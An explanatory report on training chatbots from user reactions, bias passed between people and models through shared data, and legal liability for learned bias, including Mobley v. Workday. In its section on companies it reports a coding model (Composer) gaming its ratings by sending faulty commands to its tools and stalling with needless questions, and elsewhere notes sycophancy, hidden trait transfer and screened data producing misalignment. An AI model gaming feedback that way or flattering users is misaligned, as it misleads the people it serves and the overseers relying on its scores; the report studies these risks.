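Few users press a feedback button, but many give feedback in their replies. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, examined a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. In about 27 per cent of their messages, users tried the same request again and included some feedback, while only 1.25 per cent of messages expressed praise or satisfaction.

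When a user asked for a correction, the researchers had a model rewrite its earlier answer to address the complaint. They then trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original. In a separate method, they summarised each user's past conversations and trained the model to give answers that a reward model scored as suitable for that user. Human judges preferred the two resulting models to the original model in 73 and 74 per cent of comparisons.

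Jin and colleagues acknowledge that real conversations contain harmful and inconsistent feedback. They discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original answer, along with other low-quality examples. With this filtering, the rewriting method improved the model's result in an automated evaluation by 23.4 points, compared with 2.5 without it. However, they tested how well the models followed instructions, suited individual users and reasoned, and did not test for sycophancy. An answer that suits a person's tastes may also flatter them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that showing a model a user's profile increased inappropriate agreement. Training on scores based on such profiles could make that tendency permanent.

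*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model on users' replies without a reward model. In one example, a user asks for a simple yes or no to whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. The researchers calculate how likely the model was to write each word of its reply, then recalculate with the complaint in its context. If the chance of an unwanted word falls from 50 to 5 per cent, the training signal is ln(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3. Because the signal is negative, training makes the word less likely in future, even when no user has complained.

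Training on 14,000 real conversations gave one model modest improvements on every test. The researchers had chosen conversations rich in feedback, but training on a random sample also improved results on some tests, while slightly lowering them in mathematics and coding. When a user's follow-up was unrelated to the previous answer, the training signal was close to zero, so irrelevant remarks barely affect the model.

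Kleine Buening and colleagues say that their method cannot by itself distinguish harmless from hostile feedback, and that users could exploit it to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour. Mistaken users could also be a problem. Sharma and colleagues found that assistants often back down when someone questions a correct answer. If a model backs down with the objection in its context, this method would train it to give the wrong answer before anyone objects. Nobody has shown that this happens, but the mechanism makes it worth testing.

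Even good feedback may apply only to some requests. Someone who wants a shorter email may still want a thorough explanation of a contract. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) therefore proposes a training method that applies each piece of feedback only to the kind of task it came from and ignores messages that give no reliable basis for a lasting change.

### What companies do with reactions

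The clearest example of a commercial system learning from live use is Composer, a coding model from the company Cursor. According to daily.dev, a site that summarises posts for programmers, Cursor retrained Composer on customers' reactions and released a new version every five hours. Customers kept slightly more of its edits, and dissatisfied replies fell by about 3 per cent. But the model also learned to avoid bad ratings by sending faulty commands to its own tools and by asking unnecessary questions to put off making edits.

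The model still learned to protect its score in ways that were bad for users, even though real users were involved this time. Cursor argues that such tricks are harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done will notice. That is reasonable for programming, where an edit either works or doesn't, but much less reassuring for advice about a marriage, where the person may never learn that the answer was bad. Training on reactions can also make a model more restrained. When Cursor trained its autocomplete model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions, the new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate.

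Most large chatbot companies now reserve the right to train on conversations. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator User Privacy* (2025) listed Anthropic as the only one of seven developers that did not train on them by default. By October Anthropic had switched to training on conversations unless users opted out, and Stanford University (2025) reported a study that found six leading American companies fed users' inputs back into their models. ConductAtlas (2026), which monitors AI services' policies, found in April 2026 that ChatGPT, Gemini, Character.AI and Microsoft's Copilot all trained on user data.

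Users' control over this training varies. ConductAtlas reports that OpenAI and Anthropic let people opt out in their settings, although Anthropic may still use conversations flagged for safety review. Tom's Guide's *I checked the privacy settings of every major AI chatbot* compared six chatbots and found no common standard and, in some cases, no meaningful way to opt out.

A policy that allows a company to train on conversations doesn't show how the company uses them in training. A company could use the text to teach a model how people phrase questions, or to build a filter for abuse, without rewarding answers that users liked. OpenAI has said that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to shape ChatGPT's behaviour. Most of the other companies' published policies show that users' words may be used in training, but not whether users' approval is also used.

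## Bias passed between people and machines through shared data

A chatbot conversation that a company keeps for training contains the chatbot's words as well as the user's. If the user posts one of the chatbot's answers online, other developers may train their models on it too. These are examples of data exchange, in which recorded behaviour or generated text passes between people, platforms and models and may later be used for training. A stereotype can spread this way even if nobody rewards it or notices it.

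When people express a stereotype in their writing, such as that nurses are women, a model learns it from their text. Other models may then learn it from text the first model wrote, and people read what all these models produce.

### From people's writing to a model

A program that tracks which words appear together learns to associate nurses with women from sentences such as "the nurse took off her coat", even though few people write that nurses are women.

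Suppose "nurse" appears near "her" eight times and near "his" twice in a collection of text. The pair (8, 2) can then represent the word. "Engineer" is (2, 8), "woman" is (9, 1) and "man" is (1, 9). Each pair can be drawn as an arrow on a graph, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how similar the words are, with 1 meaning that the arrows point the same way. "Nurse" scores 0.99 with "woman" and 0.35 with "man", a difference of 0.64. "Engineer" scores 0.35 with "woman" and 0.99 with "man".

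Word embeddings work on this principle but use about 300 numbers for each word. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) tested whether embeddings contain the same associations that psychologists find in people. Psychologists often measure these with the Implicit Association Test, which times people as they sort words into categories. Most people sort faster when flowers are paired with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairings are reversed.

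The researchers used cosine similarity in place of reaction times. They scored each word by taking its average similarity to one list, such as pleasant words, and subtracting its average similarity to another, such as unpleasant words. They then took the difference between the average scores of two groups of words, such as flowers and insects, and divided it by the standard deviation of the scores across both groups. The result is an effect size, which can't exceed 2.

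An earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), gives results for an embedding trained on 840 billion words from the web.

| Association | Effect size in people | Effect size in the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| White names with pleasant words, Black names with unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
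| Men with careers, women with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Men with mathematics, women with the arts | 0.82 | 1.06 |

The two columns can't be compared directly, because one is based on differences between people and the other on differences between words. The figure of 1.81 therefore doesn't mean the embedding was more sexist than the people who took the test.

The embedding also reflected facts. Across 50 occupations, the strength of a job's association with women had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in that job who were women. The same calculation therefore recovered both a prejudice about names and accurate employment statistics, and it cannot distinguish between them.

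This is strong evidence that the associations came from the text, since the program had no other source of information about the world. The method also had some effect. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues note that embeddings strengthen the patterns in simple word counts, which had given much weaker results in pilot work. But a different embedding method, trained on Google News, ranked occupations by gender in much the same way.

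*A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) criticises studies of this kind for using short word lists, often without neutral words for comparison. The test of careers and family, for example, used only eight names for each sex. Caliskan and her colleagues took their lists from earlier psychological studies, so they couldn't pick words to suit their hypothesis, but eight names may still be unrepresentative.

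The published title dropped the word "necessarily", and tests of newer systems suggest that this was the right choice. Today's language models also learn associations from text, but developers then train them further. In the hiring audits, many recent models favoured women and candidates with Black names, though other tests still found prejudice against African American Language. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, showed only a slight preference for gender stereotypes. Given pairs of nearly identical sentences, it rated the stereotypical one as more likely 55.6 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no preference. Later training can evidently hide or reverse some of the associations a model learned from text while leaving others.

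### From one model to the next

Ferrer, Such and Criado (2019), in *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics*, asked whether AI systems would leave traces of bias in the text they write. If they do, a model trained on that text could learn the bias without any new human prejudice.

Whether the bias grows depends partly on how the first model picks words. Suppose 80 per cent of the nurses in its training text are called "she", odds of 4 to 1. A model that picks words in the same proportions will also write "she" 80 per cent of the time. But developers can lower a model's temperature, a setting that controls randomness, so that it favours likely words more strongly. Halving the temperature from its normal value squares the odds to 16 to 1, and the model writes "she" 94 per cent of the time. A second model, trained on that text and used in the same way, squares the odds again,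 to 256 to 1.

| Share of nurses who are "she" in the training text | Later text all written by the previous model | Later text half human, half model |
|---|---|---|
| Original human text | 80% | 80% |
| After one model | 94% | 87% |
| After two | 99.6% | 89% |
| After three | nearly 100% | 89% |

In this example, fresh human text stops the exaggeration from growing beyond 89 per cent but doesn't remove it. *Data Feedback Loops*, a theoretical and experimental study, similarly found that the growth of bias is closely linked to whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data.

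Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, ran such a cycle with Qwen2.5-0.5B. They trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies of people in 28 professions, had it write new ones, trained it on those, and repeated this for five rounds. After each round they gave the model real biographies and asked it to choose between two professions, such as nurse and physician. Their bias score is based on how much the model's success differed between men and women in the same profession, and a higher score means more bias.

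The researchers varied the model's task and how they trained it. The model either completed real biographies from their openings or wrote whole ones after seeing three examples. The researchers either kept training the same copy of the model or started each round from an earlier copy.

| Training and writing method | Score before any model-written text | Highest score | Score after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
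| Same copy, completing openings | 13.2 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Same copy, from three examples | 13.2 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Earlier copy, completing openings | 13.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Earlier copy, from three examples | 13.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

The bias often followed existing stereotypes. When the same copy completed openings, it recognised female nurses increasingly better than male ones, and male professors increasingly better than female ones. Human text had also contributed, since the score was 10.3 before the model trained on the real biographies.

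In the one case where the score returned almost to its starting point, the model may have treated men and women more alike only because it was losing the ability to do the task. Its result on a general knowledge test had fallen from 42 to 25 per cent, about what guessing would achieve, and it was also worse at identifying professions.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before other signs of decline appear. The first round supports this, because the bias score had already risen while the knowledge score had barely changed. They also found that the model kept getting better at predicting its training text, but this is less convincing because the model had written a growing share of that text itself. The growth in bias also depended on the test, since the copy with the highest final bias score ended up preferring stereotypes slightly less on the sentence pairs than it had before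 the first round.

Longer chains of models can do more damage. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained sequences of image generators, each on pictures made by the one before. They also trained sequences of classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, each on labels from the one before. When they used photographs of celebrities, the minority sex eventually disappeared from the generated pictures.

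The outcome was hard to predict. With a set of coloured digits, the pictures drifted towards something like an 8, but the balance between the two colour groups hardly changed. With another collection of faces, the pictures deteriorated but the balance between groups remained. A bias already in the data therefore doesn't determine which group will lose out.

Mixing in real pictures greatly slowed the decline. Choosing training examples to represent groups more evenly also helped in most cases, but it couldn't help groups that the generator no longer depicted adequately. Wyllie and colleagues describe their set-up as a worst case because all the artificial data came from the immediately preceding models. Text on the web, by contrast, comes from many models and many people.

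They also found that testing each classifier against its predecessor's labels could mislead developers. The classifier appeared almost perfectly accurate and fair, even as its performance on the original data got worse. Predictive policing can mislead a police department in a similar way when patrols produce the records that seem to justify them. Developers need some human-checked data from outside the chain to see how far the models have drifted.

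### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

In these chains, an auditor could have found the bias by reading the biographies or looking at the pictures. But in 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through data that seem unrelated to that trait.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure used to test subliminal learning. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything else. They then train a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats, and ask it to name its favourite animal. In some cases, the student names cats far more often than it did before training.

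A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose that raising one weight makes a model more likely to write both "cat" and "378". A teacher trained to prefer cats has a higher value for that weight, so it writes "378" more often. A student built from the same original model learns to write "378" more often by raising the same weight, which also makes it prefer cats. In a different model, "378" may depend on another weight, so a student built from that model could learn to write "378" more often without coming to prefer cats.

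The theory of Cloud and colleagues depends on a shared starting point of this kind, and they found no transfer between models that started from different weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer between such models, but it was much weaker. They compared students of biased teachers with control students, which were trained on numbers from an unbiased model. When teacher and student were copies of the same small model, 97 per cent of the biased teachers' students preferred the teacher's animal more than any control did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two had different architectures, 14 per cent did, typically by 2.5 points.

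Tang and colleagues also tested which feature of the teacher's numbers passed on the preference. They replaced the numbers with random ones, keeping how often each number appeared but not the order. In one family of models, 40 to 92 per cent of the effect survived, which means that much of it came from how often the teacher produced each number. In another family, only 5 to 36 per cent survived.

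The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, with the model's standard opening instruction in context. Before training, the student mentioned wolves in 9 per cent of its answers. After training, it mentioned them in 50 per cent when the instruction was present, but in only 13 per cent when it was missing. The preference was in the student's weights but needed the right context to appear.

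They got these results with LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adding a small set of new weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The effect was strongest when the added set was medium-sized, and it disappeared when they adjusted all the weights. But Tang and colleagues produced it by adjusting all the weights of a smaller model, so the title's claim that it is only a by-product of LoRA looks too strong. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from an instructed teacher in only one of four models. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found transfer in models that handle pictures as well as text, and it grew stronger with more data from the teacher.

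A fondness for wolves is harmless and easy to measure, and these results don't show that a racial stereotype would pass between models as easily. The sycophancy that OLMo 3 picked up from a larger model is closer to a real fault. Companies often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, usually from the same family, and hidden transfer should be strongest within a family. To guard against it, a developer would have to examine the larger model as well as the data.

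Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data written to pass safety screening could still make a small research model misaligned.

### From models back to people

People can follow a biased machine's recommendations without learning its bias, much as a language model can follow its context without its weights changing. The people who mirrored biased hiring recommendations in a University of Washington study may have followed them without learning the bias. Researchers would have to test them again without the recommendations to find out.

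Vlasceanu and Amodio's work on image search came closer to this, because participants' assumptions about unfamiliar jobs depended on which pictures they had just seen. Yasseri and colleagues describe a study that tested for after-effects more directly. Pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles with automatic help in braking or steering. The researchers watched the drivers over several rounds, and again after switching the help off, and found effects on how drivers gave way to each other that they would have missed by measuring only immediate performance.

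Moral behaviour may be harder to change by example. Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) reviewed the evidence on whether adults imitate machines as they imitate other people in *Bad machines corrupt good morals*. The evidence was mixed but leaned towards no, and it covered only non-moral behaviour. Children seemed more susceptible.

Advice had a clearer effect. In one large experiment, advice from an AI system made people as willing to break ethical rules for profit as advice from a person did. Köbis and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet documented machines giving unethical advice in practice. That is no longer true, because GPT-4o urged users to act on impulse after an update.

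It also matters whether people know they are dealing with a machine. Yasseri and colleagues report that bots were better than humans at getting partners to cooperate in a repeated game, but lost this advantage when the partners knew they were bots. Labelling AI-written text might weaken its influence in the same way, although cooperating in a game is very different from believing a stereotype. Much of the text people read online has no such label.

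The psychologists Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot tested several of these steps together in the laboratory. In one task, people judged whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad, and showed a slight bias. A model trained on their answers exaggerated that bias. Other people then became more biased after working with the model, and the effect was larger than when people worked with other people. Glickman and Sharot attributed the difference partly to the model's exaggeration and partly to how people regard AI systems. Their experiments show that one step can lead to the next, though a quick judgment about faces is very different from a belief about nurses that someone has held for years.

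### Could the whole circuit happen in everyday use?

Even a weak influence on readers could matter if it were repeated. Suppose again that 80 per cent of the nurses in people's writing are women, which is 30 points above an even split. A model exaggerates this gap by three tenths, to 39 points, so 89 per cent of the nurses in its writing are women. Readers then move a tenth of the way towards the model, which raises the share in their own writing to 80.9 per cent. Nobody would notice such a small change, but after ten rounds the share would be about 90 per cent.

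This assumes that nothing counteracts the bias. Readers also meet real nurses, and if more men join the profession, people's writing may become less biased. Developers may also correct the model between rounds, as they seem to have done with models that read CVs. Evidence that each step can happen therefore doesn't show how strong the whole loop is, or even whether bias grows with each round.

None of these experiments followed a stereotype from a model to people and on to a later model in everyday use. To do that, researchers would need to show that people who read more of a model's text began to write differently, and that a later model learned the change from them. They could then train two copies of the later model, one with the affected writing and one without it, and compare the results. The hardest part would be distinguishing people's text from models' text. Wyllie and colleagues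 recommend that data collectors record where their data came from, as archivists do.

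## Whether "the system only reflects society" is a defence

When a bias has passed through many people and models, the company at the end of the chain can usually say the bias came from somebody else. Its defenders may add that there is nothing wrong with a system that only reflects society.

Google's reply to the video about "three black teenagers" is the best-known example of this defence. According to HuffPost UK's *Three Black Teenagers*, a spokesperson said in 2016 that image results were "a reflection of content from across the web" and that unpleasant portrayals online could affect them. The spokesperson added that the results did not express Google's own opinions or beliefs.

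Journalists drew a stronger conclusion. HuffPost UK told its readers that any biases in the results "actually come from us". Quartz's *Google search isn’t racist, society is* explained that the computer "learns everything from its human users". Written out in full, the argument is:

1. A developer fits a system to what people do.
2. The system reproduces that behaviour faithfully.
3. Nobody is to blame for reproducing something faithfully.
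4. So the fault lies with society and not with the developer.

Google's statement covered roughly the first two steps. The conclusion about blame came mostly from other people.

### Which behaviour, and how faithfully?

Saying that a system only reflects society doesn't explain why it reflects one behaviour and not another. People do many things, and a developer has to choose which of them to record and reward. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) imagines a company whose software defines a good employee as one who is rarely late, which would count against poorer people with long journeys to work. Software that defined a good employee by sales would also reflect what staff do, but it would favour different people.

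Later in 2016, Google's top results for questions about the Holocaust were leading people to neo-Nazi sites. Roberts (2016) reported that the company was at first reluctant to act, because it wanted to preserve the integrity of its algorithms, but that a week later it said it was making changes. Society had hardly changed in that week, so the episode shows that Google could decide whether to leave the results alone, although it doesn't prove that Google caused them.

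The second premise, that the system copies society accurately, needs evidence. HuffPost UK recommends a video that gives a plausible explanation for the mug shots. Photo agencies sell many pictures of smiling white teenagers because customers in Europe and America buy them. There are fewer such pictures of Black teenagers, so crime stories rise to the top of the search results instead. Even if this is right, a search engine could still exaggerate the pattern.

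Suppose 1,000 pictures online match a search phrase, and 550 are mug shots and 450 are ordinary photographs. A representative first page of 20 would have 11 mug shots and 9 ordinary photographs. A search engine that put the most common type first would show 20 mug shots. Real exaggeration may be much smaller, as Kay, Matuszek and Munson found for gender stereotypes about occupations.

But even the page with 11 mug shots would badly mislead people about Black teenagers, most of whom have never been arrested. Police photograph the people they arrest, and newspapers print the photographs, so the pictures on the web are not a fair sample of any group. A search engine that accurately reflects the web can therefore still give a false impression of the world.

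### The harm a faithful copy can do

The program at St George's Hospital Medical School copied human selectors much more faithfully, but it may still have denied interviews to dozens of applicants a year. It harmed those applicants because the school used it to reject them, rather than just to describe the selectors' prejudice. The school could not have blamed society in general either, because the program had copied the school's own staff. The same is true of any employer that trains software on its own recruiters' decisions.

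Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that the image results could influence people's beliefs even if the fault lay with society, and the experiments on image search found such effects. Google's denial that the results expressed its opinions doesn't answer this concern. *Search Engines, White Ignorance, and the Social Epistemology of Technology* argues that we should think of search engines as systems for classifying information, not as sources of testimony. A library that shelved most of its books about Black teenagers under "crime" would mislead its readers, even if no librarian believed that Black teenagers were criminals.

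A system that copies people's prejudice can also seem more trustworthy than they do. Job applicants may recognise prejudice in a recruiter's remark, but a score of 42 out of 100 looks like a measurement. Katyal argues in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that this apparent objectivity obscures inequality, and that developers can entrench past prejudice through innocent oversights. She compares the appearance of objectivity to colour-blind law, which critics say promised formal equality while hiding large inequalities between groups.

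The teenager who posted the video took a more careful position than many of the commentators. Splinter's *'Black teenagers' vs. 'white teenagers'* quotes him as saying that Google's staff weren't racist, but that "they should have more control over something like that". A company can be responsible for fixing a problem it didn't cause, just as a landlord who buys a house with a broken stair has to mend it.

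Technology companies sometimes accept responsibility for bias that other people supplied. Microsoft apologised for Tay, although users had dictated many of its insults. Google apologised when its Photos app labelled Black people as "gorillas", according to The Root's *‘3 Black Teens’ Google Search Sparks Outrage*. Noble's view that Google is responsible for its results can therefore be right even if the bias came from others.

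### What the defence gets right

The reflection defence is a good answer to a charge of malice, and it can help identify a remedy. HuffPost UK noted that Bing gave similar results, which suggests that much of the problem lay outside Google. If so, publishing more ordinary pictures of Black teenagers would improve results on every search engine, while a correction by Google would improve only its own.

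Exposing an inequality can also be useful. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of an algorithm that reveals gender stereotypes that might otherwise have gone unnoticed in a collection of stock photographs. Vlasceanu and Amodio could link image results to inequality in 52 nations only because Google had not balanced the number of men and women in the results. This is a reason to let researchers see the unaltered results, but not to show them to everyone.

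The hardest objection to answer is that altering results imposes somebody's values. Google's image results for "CEO" under-represented women, who made up 27 per cent of American chief executives at the time of Kay and colleagues' study. Google could aim for 27 per cent, to match the workforce, or for 50 per cent, to avoid suggesting that the job is for men. No calculation can decide between these aims. But leaving the results alone is also a choice, and it is harder to defend because the results then match neither the workforce nor an equal split.

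One way to limit the interference is to change only the results of general searches, so that someone who searches for mug shots still gets them. Danny Sullivan, who founded the news site Search Engine Land, suggested in a report carried by KREM, an American television station, that Google could return more positive images for a search like "black teenagers".

### Intent and effect in American law

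Discrimination law mostly covers areas such as jobs, housing and credit, so degrading search results rarely lead to a claim. Hiring software often raises the question of who is liable for a bias that nobody intended. In the United States, the answer depends on which of two kinds of discrimination the claimant alleges.

Disparate treatment means treating people worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race, and the claimant has to show intent. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, made this claim against Workday, whose software many employers use to handle applications. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through it since 2017 and been rejected every time, once at 1.50 in the morning, less than an hour after applying.

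In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. Mobley had argued that Workday knew about the discriminatory effects of its tools, but knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it. A developer whose model had picked up a bias from its users could usually answer that it didn't intend the bias, even if it knew about it, so the reflection defence often works against this kind of claim.

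This defence works much less well against a claim of disparate impact, which doesn't require intent. Lin allowed Mobley's disparate-impact claims to continue. The claimant has to show a significant disparity between groups, a specific practice, and a causal link between them. In a case about race or sex, the employer can reply that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative that discriminates less.

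In 1978, US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Under it, a gap generally counts as evidence of disparate impact if one group's selection rate is less than 80 per cent of the rate of the group selected most often. The imaginary firm in the section on hiring took on 24 per cent of its male applicants and 15 per cent of its female applicants, so the women's rate was 62.5 per cent of the men's, below the threshold. Software that selected men and women at the same rates as the firm's recruiters would have the same ratio and would also fail the test.

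The rule is only a rough guide. If a firm hires three out of five men and two out of five women, the ratio is 67 per cent, but hiring one more woman would close the gap. If software passes 60 per cent of 10,000 men and 57 per cent of 10,000 women, the ratio is 95 per cent, well above the rule's threshold, yet a gap that size would almost never arise by chance. Courts therefore also consider statistical significance.

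### Mobley v. Workday

Workday argued that anti-discrimination law did not cover it because it only sold software. Lin ruled that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has handed it a traditional part of hiring, such as rejecting applicants. A company that sells spreadsheets would not be liable if an employer used one to filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision.

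Lin also considered a vendor that secretly designs its software to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers who use it don't know, so they have no discriminatory intent. If the vendor couldn't be liable as their agent, it seemed nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

Mobley also alleges that one Workday tool can learn that an employer disfavours members of a protected group and then recommend fewer of them, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Workday said that the tool only connects employers to other companies' AI features, but it had offered no evidence for this.

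Workday had also argued that if its software catered to each employer's prejudices, as Mobley alleged, he had not identified a specific practice that he could challenge. Lin disagreed, because rejections by so many employers in different industries made it plausible that the tools shared a discriminatory component. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim.

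Workday's argument could still matter later in the case. If a system learns a different bias from each employer, it is harder to prove that the same practice harmed all the applicants. The source of a bias may therefore affect whether people can sue together, even when it doesn't excuse the developer.

Several rulings in 2026 went against Workday. Lin held that the federal age discrimination law covers job applicants as well as employees, as HR Dive reported, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately. In June she ruled on the claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday can be directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are. On this reasoning, a vendor could not escape liability just by showing that the employers were innocent.

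The claim may be much harder to prove than to get into court. In May 2026 another judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood write in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the data were protected because Workday's lawyers had curated them. The claimants therefore have to find other evidence of a disparity.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age claim, which more than 15,000 people had joined. It also opposed a wider class action over race, sex, age and disability, which it said could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened most of the 15,000. It also says that the claimants' expert did not analyse age, because the available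 data did not include it, and gave no opinion on causation.

Workday also argues that claimants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. These reports are poor evidence of the feature's effect, because people who join such a lawsuit have usually been rejected many times and would report rejections from both groups of employers whatever the feature did. Comparing the two groups is sensible, but the comparison would need to cover all applicants, including those who were successful.

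Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

### Federal and state changes in 2025 and 2026

The federal government has largely withdrawn from cases about unintended discrimination. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the commission had earlier supported Mobley, citing guidance on AI in hiring that it later deleted. A president's order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still bring these claims themselves, but they can expect less federal help.

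States have taken different approaches. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, calls Connecticut's provision on employers' liability the strictest of any state.

| State and start date | Main rule | Does it help the company that the bias was learned? |
|---|---|---|
| California, October 2025 | Employers may not use automated tools that discriminate. Courts can consider whether they tested for bias. | Not if the claim is about effects |
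| Illinois, January 2026 | Employers may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating, or use postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. | No |
| Texas, January 2026 | Nobody may develop or use AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Disparate impact alone does not prove intent. | Usually |
| Connecticut, October 2026 | Employers may not use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim. | No |

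The same biased tool could therefore break the Illinois law but not the Texas one. An employer in Texas could still face a claim under federal law if the tool had a disparate impact.

New York City's older Local Law 144 relies on publicity. Employers that use automated hiring tools must have them audited for bias every year and publish the results, including ratios like those in the four-fifths rule. The law sets no minimum ratio, so employers can keep using a tool that does badly in the audit. Mills reports that fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but a state audit in December 2025 found problems with enforcement.

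### European law and feedback loops

European law calls disparate impact "indirect discrimination". Zuiderveen Borgesius explains that intent is irrelevant here too, so an organisation can't avoid liability by showing that its system learned the bias from other people. It can still avoid liability with an objective justification, meaning that the practice has a legitimate aim and is proportionate to it. The claimant first has to show that an apparently neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. This can be very difficult because, for example, a woman whose bank refuses her a loan online can't see how many other women it has refused.

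Some unfair treatment falls outside these laws. For example, software might learn to reject people who apply late at night. If these applicants were no more likely than others to belong to any protected group, most discrimination laws would not help them, however arbitrary the rule was.

The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers that apply without proof of discrimination. Under Article 15, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. They must also deal with any feedback loops that remain. Hiring tools, including those that target job adverts, are high-risk under the Act. The Article 15 duty was to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for hiring and the other high-risk uses that the Act lists.

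Article 15 could apply to the adaptive hiring tools that Rieke and Bogen describe. Once such a tool has learned from a recruiter to rank women lower, the recruiter sees fewer of them and has fewer chances to choose one. The developer could limit how far one recruiter's choices affect the ranking, or regularly move some lower-ranked applicants to the top. The developer could not use the recruiter's bias as an excuse, because its duty is to stop the system from feeding that bias back.

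The Act's list of high-risk uses leaves out some of the clearest examples of feedback loops. It includes tools that assess whether a particular person will commit a crime, but apparently not software like PredPol that scores places. It also leaves out search engines, though a separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest ones to assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination.
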